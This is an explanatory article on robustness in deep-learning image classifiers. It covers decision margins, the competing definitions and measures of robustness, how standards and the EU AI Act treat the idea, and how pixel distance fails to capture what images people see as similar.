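# Recognition robustness in deep learning image models: the same judgment on similar images

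## How an image model reaches a judgment

Recognition robustness is the extent to which a computer program that recognises what is in a picture gives the same judgment on similar images. Deep learning, the method behind most current image recognition, often produces models that do well on ordinary tests but are not robust.

An image model can label two photographs differently even when they look the same to a person. For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) used a Samsung Galaxy S10 to take two pictures of a water bottle about a second apart (elsewhere the paper says a couple of seconds). They triggered the camera by software so that nobody touched the phone between shots, and the two pictures are identical to the naked eye. MobileNetV2, a small image model that Google researchers designed for phones, labeled one picture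 "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

The bottle did not change between the two photographs. A camera sensor adds random noise to every exposure, so two photographs of a motionless scene almost never match in every pixel, but the difference between these two was very small. One of the model's two judgments is wrong. All image models make mistakes, but this one also changed its judgment between pictures that were the same for any human purpose. To explain that change, we start with the arithmetic that turns a picture into a label.

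### From pixels to scores

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each consisting of three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. The standard form of MobileNetV2 takes a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3). A phone photograph is much larger, so software shrinks it first. The model receives only these numbers, which include no record of any nearly identical picture the camera took a second earlier.

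MobileNetV2 is a classifier, a model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. In the bottle test, its list came from ImageNet. According to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), ImageNet contains over 14 million photographs sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories, and its best-known test uses 1,000 of those categories. "Bubble" and "water bottle" are both among the 1,000.

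The simplest way to get from pixels to a label is a weighted sum. A lecture from Stanford CS231n (2025), a computer vision course, gives a toy example with an image of four pixels (56, 231, 24 and 2) and three possible labels: cat, dog and ship. Each label has one weight per pixel, plus a constant. The weights for dog are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the score for dog is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. Calculated the same way, the score for cat is −96.8 and the score for ship is 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95, which omits ship's constant of −1.2). Dog has the highest score, so the judgment is "dog". A change in any one pixel changes the scores. Raising the second pixel from 231 to 232, for example, raises the score for dog by 1.3 and lowers the score for cat by 0.5.

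A deep network chains many steps of this kind. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes such a network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, applies a nonlinear function to the result and passes the output on. Without the nonlinear function, the chain of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the whole network could do no more than the four-pixel toy.

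*MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) gives the full sequence of layers for the model that judged the bottle. The first layer slides 32 small filters across the image. Each filter is a set of weights for a patch three pixels wide and three high, and the result is a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 32 numbers at each. A series of blocks then processes this grid. Nearly every block expands the numbers at each position sixfold, filters them across neighbouring positions, and compresses them into a shorter list. In the first two steps, a nonlinear function replaces anything below zero with zero and anything above six with six. The grid shrinks to 7 by 7 over the sequence, so each position in the later layers draws on a large part of the image, and the list at each position grows to 320 numbers.

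One more layer lengthens those lists to 1,280 numbers per position. The model then averages over the 49 positions, which leaves 1,280 numbers for the whole picture. The last step works like the toy example, but with 1,280 computed features instead of four pixels. It computes one weighted sum for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and that sum is the label's score. The whole computation uses 3.4 million weights and about 300 million multiplications and additions. Sandler and colleagues timed it at 75 milliseconds on a Google Pixel 1 phone.

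Researchers often call the scores *logits*. In the notation of Duke University's *Back-Propagation and Networks for Recognition*, a set of lecture slides, the rule for the judgment is

ŷ = arg max_k z_k

where z_k is the score for label k. In words, the judgment ŷ is the label with the highest score. The rule takes no account of how far ahead the winner is. A label that leads by a hair and a label that leads by a mile come out as the same one-word answer.

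### Margin and decision boundary

Suppose a classifier has only three labels and scores one photograph of the bottle 2.1 for bottle, 2.0 for bubble and 0.5 for vase. The softmax function, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Here the powers are about 8.17, 7.39 and 1.65, which add up to about 17.20. The probabilities are therefore about 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, and the judgment is "bottle".

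Now suppose a second photograph, with slightly different sensor noise, lowers the bottle score by 0.06 and raises the bubble score by 0.06.

| Label | Score, first photo | Probability | Score, second photo | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottle | 2.10 | 0.47 | 2.04 | 0.45 |
| bubble | 2.00 | 0.43 | 2.06 | 0.46 |
| vase | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) No probability has moved by more than about 0.03, yet the judgment is now "bubble". The softmax step did not cause the switch, because it keeps the scores in the same order, so the label with the highest score always has the highest probability. The probabilities are positive and add up to one, but the formula does not guarantee that labels with a probability of 0.47 are right 47 percent of the time.

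A small shift in the scores can change the label only if the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest, is also small. The label cannot change as long as every score moves by less than half the margin. In the first photograph the margin is 0.1, so the label changes if the top score falls by 0.06 and the second rises by 0.06. With a margin of 3, the same shifts would not change the label. A near tie is probably typical of unstable labels, since Cidon and colleagues found that most of the unstable labels in their study had low confidence.

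Most of the theory of robustness describes these facts geometrically. Each image is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each number. The classifier divides this space into regions, one per label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the top label changes. On the boundary, the two highest scores are equal and the margin is zero. The two bottle photographs are very close together in this space, but one is in the "bubble" region and the other is in the "water bottle" region, so a boundary runs between them. Because every operation in the network is continuous, the scores would change without a jump if someone gradually blended the first photograph into the second, and the top label would have to change somewhere along the way.

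In the four-pixel toy example, the boundary between any two labels is flat because the difference between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A deep network's boundaries are more complicated. *From Linear Models to Neural Networks*, an online text on machine learning, describes such a network as a transformation of the input followed by a linear classifier, with training fitting the transformation and the boundary together. In MobileNetV2, the boundaries are flat in the space of the 1,280 final features, but in the space of pixels they can curve in ways that nobody designed and nobody can determine by looking at the weights.

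A margin measures how far apart two scores are, which makes it an incomplete guide to robustness. It doesn't directly measure how many pixels must change, or by how much, before the scores meet. That also depends on how steeply the scores rise and fall around the image. An image with a large margin may still be close to the boundary if the scores change quickly near it.

### What test accuracy measures

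Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs the model on images whose correct labels are known, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a penalty called the loss. For classifiers, the usual loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In the invented example, with "bottle" as the correct label, the loss is about 0.75 on the first photograph and 0.80 on the second. The two outputs are nearly equally good by this measure, although one judgment is right and the other wrong. The standard loss also treats each image separately, with no term that compares the outputs on two images that look the same.

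Training accuracy is the share of training images that a model judges correctly. It can overstate how well the model judges new images, since a network with millions of weights may fit peculiarities of the training images. Researchers therefore report test accuracy, the share of correct judgments on images that played no part in training. This procedure became the norm from 2010 onwards through the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest whose organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describe it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the paper behind one entry, lists 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation (trial runs during development) and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels were withheld. Researchers often use the 50,000 validation images as the test set instead, as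 that paper did for most of its experiments.

Two measures of accuracy are common. Top-1 accuracy counts a judgment as correct only if the highest-scoring label is the right one. Sandler and colleagues reported a top-1 accuracy of 72.0 percent for MobileNetV2 on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy counts a judgment as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring. Wichmann and Geirhos report that the top-5 error of the best entries in the ImageNet contest fell from 25.8 percent in 2011 to 16.4 percent in 2012, when a deep network first won, and later to below 1 percent. Top-5 accuracy would probably have hidden the bottle problem, because a label that drops from first place to second still counts as correct.

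Top-1 accuracy can hide the problem too. Imagine 100 scenes, each photographed twice within a second, and two classifiers that both get 72 of the first photographs right and 72 of the second. The first classifier is right on both photographs of the same 72 scenes and wrong on both photographs of the other 28. The second fails on 28 scenes in the first round and a different 28 in the second, so it is right once and wrong once in 56 scenes. An ordinary test set, however large, would not reveal the difference, because it normally contains only one photograph of each scene. Cidon and colleagues found this pattern on five phones. Accuracy ranged only from 59 to 64 percent, but about 15 percent of the images got a right label on one phone and a wrong one on another.

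So a changed judgment, a wrong judgment and a fall in average accuracy are separate events. The judgment on the bottle pair changes from wrong to right, but if another pair in the test changes from right to wrong, average accuracy stays the same. A judgment can also change from one wrong label to another, such as from "bubble" to "vase", which doesn't affect the number of correct answers. A classifier that labels every picture "bubble" never changes its judgment but is nearly always wrong.

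Much of the research on robustness uses two datasets that are far smaller than ImageNet and take less computation to experiment on. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky helped create and describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*, has 70,000 handwritten digits in shades of grey. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, according to Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*.

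Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a text question as input and respond in text. Their judgment is this response, which they generate one word or part of a word at a time, using scores for the possible next ones. The response does not have to come from a fixed list of labels.

The question for both kinds of model is whether they give the same judgment on two images that look alike to a person.

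## What it means to give the same judgment on similar images

Suppose a model judges an image x and then a very similar image x′. Researchers have decided whether the second judgment is a failure by comparing it with one of three things: the model's own judgment on x, the correct label of x, or the correct label of x′. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted earlier work by which comparison it used and found that whether a model looks robust can depend on the comparison.

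In their notation, h(x) is the model's judgment on an image x, and c(x) is the correct label. An image is "near" x if it lies within a chosen radius of x. How to measure distance between images is a separate problem. The three definitions are as follows.

| Definition | The model fails at x if some x′ near x has | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the judgment changes |
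| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | the judgment on the altered image differs from the original's correct label |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the judgment on the altered image differs from that image's own correct label |

Every image is at distance zero from itself, so it counts as one of its own similar images. An image that the model misjudges from the start therefore automatically fails under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions. It can still pass under the prediction-change definition, which does not depend on the correct label.

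Diochnos and colleagues name two assumptions under which all three definitions coincide. Initial correctness means the model is right about the original image, so h(x) = c(x). Truth proximity means all images near x have the same correct label as x, so c(x′) = c(x). If both hold, h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label, so all three definitions compare h(x′) with that label. With truth proximity alone, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions still agree, but prediction change can differ from them.

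Truth proximity is a safe assumption for two photographs that nobody can tell apart, but it's less safe for larger changes. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) tested traffic-sign classifiers on mirror images, but only for signs whose class stays the same when flipped. A "keep right" sign becomes a "keep left" sign in the mirror, so a model that gave both images the same label would be wrong about at least one of them.

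### Five points on a line

A toy example shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose the images are numbers between 0 and 1, and each is labeled "low" or "high". The correct label switches from low to high at 0.5, but the model switches at 0.6. It therefore mislabels every number from 0.5 up to 0.6, and this range is the error region. The test set has five points, and the radius is 0.05.

| Point | Truth | Model | Neighbours | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
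|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | low | low | 0.25 to 0.35 | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.47 | low | low | 0.42 to 0.52 | pass | pass | fail |
| 0.53 | high | low | 0.48 to 0.58 | pass | fail | fail |
| 0.62 | high | high | 0.57 to 0.67 | fail | fail | fail |
| 0.90 | high | high | 0.85 to 0.95 | pass | pass | pass |
| Failures | | | | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The model gets only the point 0.53 wrong, so its accuracy is 4 out of 5. The points 0.30 and 0.90 are far from both switches and pass under every definition.

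The model labels 0.47 and all its neighbours low. Its judgment never changes, and it always matches the true label of 0.47. But the neighbours from 0.50 to 0.52 have the true label high, so the model gets them wrong, and 0.47 fails only under the error-region definition.

The model labels everything up to 0.58 low, so it is wrong at 0.53 and stays wrong at nearby values. The point passes under prediction change because the label stays the same. It fails under the other two definitions even before anything is altered, because the label is already wrong.

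At 0.62, the model is right, but a small decrease to below 0.6 changes its judgment to low, although the correct answer is still high. All three definitions count this as a failure. Of the five points, only this one fits the usual idea of a fragile image model, in which a correct judgment becomes wrong after a change that should not matter.

Both assumptions hold at 0.30, 0.62 and 0.90, where the definitions agree. Truth proximity fails at 0.47, and both assumptions fail at 0.53.

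If the model's switch is moved to 0.5, the model is right about every number. It then has no failures under the error-region definition, but two under each of the other definitions, because 0.47 and 0.53 are both within 0.05 of the new switch. Prediction change therefore rates the perfect model (two failures) as worse than the flawed one (one failure). Diochnos and colleagues object more generally that a model that equals the truth has no failures in the error-region sense at any radius, but can have many in the other two senses. They recommend the error-region definition as the default for that reason.

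They also define robustness as the average distance from a point to the nearest failure. For the flawed model, the distances to the error region are 0.20, 0.03, 0, 0.02 and 0.30, which average 0.11. The distances to the nearest change of judgment are 0.30, 0.13, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.30, which average 0.164. The model looks about 50 percent more robust by the second measure.

The gap can be much wider. Diochnos and colleagues analyse in detail a problem whose inputs are strings of zeros and ones, where the distance between two strings is the number of digits that differ. The correct answer is "yes" if certain digits are all 1 and "no" otherwise. Suppose that four digits matter, but the model has learned to require those four and 36 others. By their formula, one must change 20 digits of a random string, on average, to change the model's judgment, but five changes at most are enough to produce an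 error. Setting the four relevant digits to 1 makes the correct answer "yes", while the model almost always still answers "no" because some of the other 36 are zero.

The error-region definition is hard to apply in practice. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that testers usually have a correct label only for x, not for x′, so they cannot measure error-region failures. Wang and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition instead. Diochnos and colleagues would reply that defining robustness is a separate question from estimating it. The dispute matters little for images that look identical to a person, because truth proximity holds and the original's label can be used for the altered copy.

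### Consistency and correctness

Consistency is the share of similar image pairs on which the model gives the same judgment. It corresponds to prediction change, since a pair lowers consistency only if the judgment changes.

High consistency is useful only if accuracy is also decent. A model that labels every picture "cat" is 100 percent consistent, but on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the images show cats, it would be right only 10 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of measures based on prediction change, since a network can satisfy them by always making the same incorrect prediction.

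Robust accuracy combines the two. It is the share of images that the model judges correctly under every allowed perturbation:

robust accuracy = share of images x for which h(x′) = c(x) for all x′ near x

The allowed perturbations include no change at all, so the model must classify the original image correctly and keep that judgment under every other allowed perturbation. On the line, the flawed model is correct at four of the five points (all but 0.53) and keeps its judgment at four (all but 0.62). It does both at only three points, so its robust accuracy is 60 percent. Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy or the share of images on which the judgment holds under every allowed perturbation.

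Robust accuracy follows the corrupted-instance definition, so it also counts the point 0.47 as a success even though the model misclassifies some of its neighbours.

For a classifier, the same judgment most obviously means the same top label. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, add a stricter test, because other software often uses the list of numbers that a network computes just before the label. They take that list for an image, find the image with the most similar list among 1,300 others from the same class, and check whether a slightly shifted copy of the first image has the same closest match. If the numbers do not change at all, no label computed from them can change, but the numbers can change a good deal without changing the label. For a vision-language model, two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, so a tester also needs a rule for when they match.

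### The average perturbation and the worst one

There are usually many images near x, and a model may keep its judgment on most of them and lose it on a few. Shifman and Weiss give one formula for the average and one for the worst case. They study shifts of the picture by a few pixels, where I is an image, Δ is the shift, T(I, Δ) is the shifted image and f is the model's output. Consistency is

E over I and Δ of [ f(I) = f(T(I, Δ)) ]

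The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they are not, and E stands for the average over all images and all allowed shifts. For the worst case, they replace the average over shifts with a minimum:

E over I of [ min over Δ of ( f(I) = f(T(I, Δ)) ) ]

The minimum for an image is 1 if the output is the same for every allowed shift, and 0 if any allowed shift changes it. Shifman and Weiss call this quantity adversarial robustness because it describes what happens when an opponent picks the shift. Worst-case consistency is a plainer name, and it doesn't suggest correctness, which neither formula measures because neither includes the correct label.

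Shifting each of 100 images by one pixel in eight directions (up, down, left, right and the four diagonals) gives 800 pairs of an original and a shifted copy. If 20 of the images change label under exactly one shift and the other 80 never change, the judgment is the same in 780 of the 800 pairs, a consistency of 97.5 percent. But only 80 of the 100 images keep their label under all eight shifts, so worst-case consistency is 80 percent.

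The 20 changes could also be concentrated in a few images. If two images changed under all eight shifts and a third under four, consistency would still be 97.5 percent, but worst-case consistency would be 97 percent. We can't tell from consistency alone which of these models we have. With eight shifts per image, the share of images that can change label is between one and eight times the share of pairs that change, and this range widens as more perturbations are allowed. Shifman and Weiss report such a gap for DINOv2, a large image model from Meta, whose consistency under one-pixel shifts is 97.6 percent on average and 93.5 percent in the worst case.

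The choice between own judgment and correct label, and the choice between average and worst case, give four measures.

| | Compared with the model's own judgment on x | Compared with the correct label of x |
|---|---|---|
| Average over perturbations | consistency | accuracy on perturbed images |
| Every perturbation | worst-case consistency | robust accuracy |

Which row to use depends mostly on where the perturbations come from. If they come from an attacker, an average is irrelevant, since the attacker will not pick a perturbation at random. If they come from a noisy sensor, Wang and colleagues argue that the worst case can mislead. The worst-case measure reduces each image to a yes or no and discards how often the model fails on the images that get a "no".

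Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans, where equipment differs between hospitals and adds random noise. Suppose one network withstands every perturbation on 80 percent of scans but is often fooled by noise on the other 20 percent. If "often" means half the time, it misdiagnoses 10 percent of noisy scans. A second network gets 95 percent of noisy scans right, although few scans are safe against every perturbation. The first network has better robust accuracy, but patients would be better off with the second. Wang and colleagues present their average measure as a complement to the worst-case one, which seems right because neither number can be worked out from the other.

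Berghoff and colleagues used a worst-case measure, although they mostly studied everyday changes such as noise, rotation and different lighting. They trained two classifiers on 43 classes of German traffic signs and gave each a robustness score. The score is the share of correctly classified images that keep the correct label under every transformation in a chosen set, such as all rotations up to 15 degrees. It therefore measures worst-case consistency, but only on the original images that the model gets right. Multiplying the score by ordinary accuracy gives robust accuracy, so a model with 99 percent accuracy and a robustness score of 86.5 percent would have a robust accuracy of about 85.6 percent.

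The score excludes images the model judged wrongly at the start, because those fail trivially and would mix ordinary error into a measure of fragility. With those images excluded, the score isn't enough on its own to judge a model, because a model that is right about very few images, but consistently right about those, would score 100 percent.

The two traffic-sign classifiers show how little accuracy may reveal about this. One was right on 99.0 percent of ordinary test images and the other on 97.4 percent. When Berghoff and colleagues allowed a small change to every pixel, about half the images held up for the less accurate classifier and virtually none for the more accurate one. (The two also differed in structure and in the size of image they took in, and Berghoff and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the variation in scores.)

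The score also depends on which transformations the test includes. In one comparison, the judgment held for 94.7 percent of images under shifting and 93.0 percent under rescaling, but only 85.5 percent under the two combined. A claim of robustness is therefore incomplete unless it names the transformations. A score from testing is also more likely to be too high than too low, because a search through possible transformations can miss one that causes an error, but every error it finds is real.

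### What standards and law require

International standards mostly define robustness as a steady level of performance, which differs from all four measures above. The usual wording comes from ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses a draft of that standard, under which a system is robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances".

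The same words appear in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021). A note there says that the document deals mainly with changes in the input data, but that the definition is broad enough to include, for example, hardware failure. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, has "level of functional correctness" where its draft had "level of performance". According to arc42, a website on software quality, "performance" is an awkward word here because software engineers normally use it for speed and efficiency, while AI researchers use it for how well a system does its task.

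A classifier can be equally accurate on two rounds of photographs, or before and after a perturbation, and still change its judgment on some images, though its accuracy limits how many. Suppose it is right on 90 percent of images before a perturbation and on 90 percent after it. It must have been right both times on at least 80 percent of them, so consistency could be anywhere from 80 to 100 percent.

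If accuracy is A both before and after the images are changed, and A is at least one half, then consistency is at least 2A − 1. For MobileNetV2, which has an accuracy of 72 percent, this minimum is 44 percent, and for a model with an accuracy of 99 percent, it is 98 percent. Unchanged accuracy is therefore weak evidence of consistent judgments unless the model is very accurate.

A fall in accuracy gives only a lower bound on the share of judgments that changed. If accuracy drops from 90 to 87 percent, at least 3 percent of judgments must have changed, but as many as 23 percent may have.

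The later parts of the ISO/IEC series use a separate term, stability, for unchanged output. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a property holds. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. For a classifier, the test is whether a particular decision holds for every input in a specified set, so stability is a worst-case notion. One example in Part 2 starts from an image that a model correctly classifies as a car and requires the model to Label every rotation of it within 5 degrees "car" as well. This example requires more than stability because the original label must also be correct.

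ISO/IEC adds in Part 2 that a stability criterion relies on prior knowledge of the expected output and suits a set of inputs whose expected answers are known to be similar. This requirement is equivalent to truth proximity. Without it, the criterion would require a model to give the same judgment on inputs that should be judged differently.

Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft on statistical methods circulated for comment in December 2025, comes closest to separating a steady level of performance from steady judgments. It notes that "maintaining performance" can mean different things in practice, because a user may expect the output to stay exactly the same or to change within a limit. It then describes two main kinds of test.

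One kind of robustness test measures performance under expected and unexpected conditions, and passes the system if the drop is below a threshold fixed in advance. The other kind applies a perturbation to each test case and counts the percentage of cases in which the response is not what it should be. A classifier with 90 percent accuracy under both conditions would pass the first test at any threshold, even if some of its judgments had changed. The second test would catch those changes. As the draft mentions, tests that compare outputs also don't need correct labels, so a tester can run them on any set of images, but they can't distinguish a consistently right answer from a consistently wrong one.

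An older ISO/IEC report from 2020, TR 24028, blurs this last distinction. According to Wang, Ai and colleagues, it describes robustness in classification as the ability to "consistently classify" known inputs and inputs within a certain range of them. They then explain this as classifying such inputs *correctly*. The first wording describes consistency, while the second is close to robust accuracy, and the always-"cat" model meets only the first.

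The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is looser still. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. "Consistently" applies to these levels, not to pairs of similar inputs. The article also lists adversarial examples among the attacks that security measures should address where appropriate. It sets no figures and does not specify whether to measure unchanged judgments, correct judgments or a steady average. A company could cite any of the four measures in the table above, or a small drop in accuracy, and claim to have shown robustness.

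### The missing definition

Researchers have not defined robustness much more exactly than legislators have, at least outside the study of deliberate attacks. For *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021), Drenkow, Sani and colleagues searched an engineering database for work published between January 2012 and July 2021 and selected 53 studies of robustness to natural changes such as noise, blur and weather. They found that formal mathematical definitions of robustness were "largely absent" from these studies. The review excluded work that dealt only with attacks, where definitions like those that Diochnos and colleagues compared were already in use.

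The 53 studies instead used measures, most of which track the level of accuracy. The most common was plain classification accuracy on altered images. Two studies used a "robustness score", which is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones and is different from the traffic-sign score of the same name. A model that falls from 80 to 72 percent scores 0.9, while a model that stays at 80 percent scores 1 even if 40 percent of its judgments have changed. One exception is flip probability, which measures how often the judgment changes between versions of the same picture.

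Drenkow and colleagues propose a framework based on how an image is produced. A scene contains the objects of interest and an environment with its weather and lighting. A sensor captures the scene, and software then processes the result, for example by compressing it. Each stage has common and rare conditions, and a robust model copes with both. In their example, a model classifies street signs in Florida. Snow there is a rare condition within the same setting, so it tests robustness. Moving to a country with different signs changes the setting itself, which they treat as a separate problem.

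This framework helps determine what a model should be robust to, and draws attention to conditions that are too rare in ordinary test sets. Applying it exactly would require knowing how likely each condition is, and Drenkow and colleagues concede that these probabilities are usually unknown. The framework also aims to preserve performance. Two photographs of a bottle taken a second apart in good light involve no rare condition, so it does little to explain why a model would label them differently.

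Later work is more exact about single images. Shifman and Weiss specify which shifts they allow and what has to stay the same. Wang, Ai and colleagues collect several versions of a definition called local robustness. In its common form, a network F is locally robust at an image x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance δ of x. Worst-case consistency is then the share of test images at which a model is locally robust.

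The survey finds no agreed definition of robustness for a model as a whole. It cites an argument by Leino and colleagues that no model that uses more than one label can be locally robust at every possible image, because such a model has a decision boundary and some images lie arbitrarily close to it. On the line, a number just below the model's switch and a number just above it get different labels, wherever the switch is.

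Leino and colleagues avoid this by letting the model give no answer for some inputs. If the model on the line gave no answer between 0.575 and 0.625, no two numbers within 0.05 of each other would get conflicting labels. But it would also give no answer at 0.62, which it used to label correctly.

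## When two images count as similar

All the measures in the previous section depend on which images count as near x. Researchers most often decide this by pixel distance, which is the size of a perturbation measured in pixel values. Pixel distance is quick to calculate and convenient for proofs, but it often doesn't match how similar the images look to people.

### Pixel distance

Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255 first, so that they run from 0 to 1. They then measure a perturbation by the largest change to any value, by the number of pixels that change, or by the Euclidean distance, which extends the ordinary distance between two points to many dimensions:

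d(x, x′) = √[(x₁ − x′₁)² + (x₂ − x′₂)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²]

Suppose all 150,528 values of an image change by 4 of the 255 levels. Each difference is 4/255, or about 0.0157, so the Euclidean distance is 0.0157 × √150,528, or about 6.1. Most people would hardly notice this change. The table compares it with other changes to an image of the same size.

| Change | Largest change | Pixels changed | Euclidean distance |
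|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 4 levels | 0.016 | 50,176 | 6.1 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| A fine checkerboard shifts by one pixel | 1 | 50,176 | 388 |
| An all-white image turns black | 1 | 50,176 | 388 |

Each square of the fine checkerboard is one pixel wide, so a shift by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest change possible by all three measures, yet the pattern looks the same. Turning a white image black gives the same distances, but nobody would confuse those two images, so no cutoff on pixel distance can count the two checkerboards as similar and the white and black images as different. Photographs are less extreme, but *ChatVis* (2025), a paper on software for scientific images, notes that two slightly misaligned pictures also score badly when compared pixel by pixel, although a person finds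 them very similar.

A small pixel distance can also hide a change that matters. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) gives the example of a digit that people read as a 6 until a single pixel changes, and then as a 5. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, at a Euclidean distance of 19 from the original. They describe random noise of the same size as imperceptible. A distance of 19 spread evenly over 150,528 values changes each one by about 12 levels out of 255. The same distance is enough to change every value by 0.3 of the full range in a single patch of about 37 by 37 pixels, which could cover a small bird.

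Limiting the largest change instead does not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes of at most 16 levels made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print. Random changes of that size do not have this effect.

### Over-sensitivity and over-invariance

A model is over-sensitive if its judgment changes when the correct label does not, as with the water bottle, and over-invariant if its judgment stays the same when the correct label changes. Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model to keep the same judgment under every perturbation within a fixed pixel distance can make it over-invariant instead of over-sensitive.

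For a given image, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently. A model that keeps its label only under changes smaller than ε* may still fail on larger changes that wouldn't alter the label people give, such as a shift. But if the model keeps its label under all changes up to some distance beyond ε*, it must give the original label to at least one image that people would label differently.

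Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only dataset at the time with models trained to withstand large perturbations. In one of their examples, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but an over-invariant model still labels the image a 3.

The researchers wrote a program to produce such images. It takes a digit and searches the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then finds the groups of pixels where the two digits differ strongly and copies over only some of them, to keep the perturbation small. A second version limits the change in each pixel to 0.3 or 0.4 and moves every pixel toward the other digit within that limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

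Forty people labeled the results. Tramèr and colleagues counted an image as class-changing if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label. The first version of the program produced class-changing images for 55 of 100 digits, with about 26 changed pixels on average. The second version did so for 21 of 100 digits at a limit of 0.3 and 37 at a limit of 0.4. At the 0.4 limit, 88 percent of the handmade images were class-changing.

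The most telling test used a model whose developers had proved that it keeps the correct label on at least 87 percent of MNIST test images under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the program's images within that limit, the model's labels matched people's only 60 percent of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 63 percent according to its detailed results. On the handmade images they matched 12 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

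The model gave 96 percent of the program's images the label of the original digit, while people gave 37 percent of them a new label. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the original label is right for every image within 0.4 of the original image, and that label is wrong for many of these images.

Two other models show the exchange most clearly.

| Model | Robust accuracy under attack, changes up to 0.3 | Agreement with people on class-changing images, changes up to 0.3 |
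|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% |
| Trained to withstand changes up to 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

The figures in the second column come from only the 21 of the program's 100 digits at this limit that met the 70 percent rule. But every defended model in the study agreed with people less often than the undefended one, at both limits and on the images with few changed pixels.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal over-invariance because MNIST digits are all centred and upright, and the test set contains none like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST. This clue survives perturbations of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted copies made models agree with people more often, but models also trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended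 model.

### Lists, learned metrics, photographs and people

A tester can also list changes that should not matter, such as small shifts and rotations, instead of measuring distance. The shifted checkerboard then counts as similar, but any harmless change missing from the list does not. The list can also allow harmful changes. Tramèr and colleagues let their program rotate digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 of 28 pixels and resize them by up to 50 percent. They expected these changes to preserve the label, but had people check the results and discarded any image whose label had changed. The tester also needs to limit how often a change can be repeated, because nine rotations of 20 degrees turn a 6 into a 9.

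Learned perceptual metrics are designed to measure similarity as people see it. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). *CLPIPS* (2026) describes LPIPS as running both images through a trained network, rescaling the features from several layers, and taking a weighted Euclidean distance between the two sets of features. DreamSim, a later metric, focuses on properties such as pose, perspective and style, according to *Multi-Objective Optimization for Synthetic-to-Real Style Transfer* (2026).

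Such metrics can detect similarities that pixel distance misses. For example, two crops from one photograph of gravel look alike although their pixels don't match. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of real crops with 10,000 pairs containing one real and one artificial crop. Of the three metrics it tested, DreamSim most consistently rated two real crops as closer than a real crop and an artificial one.

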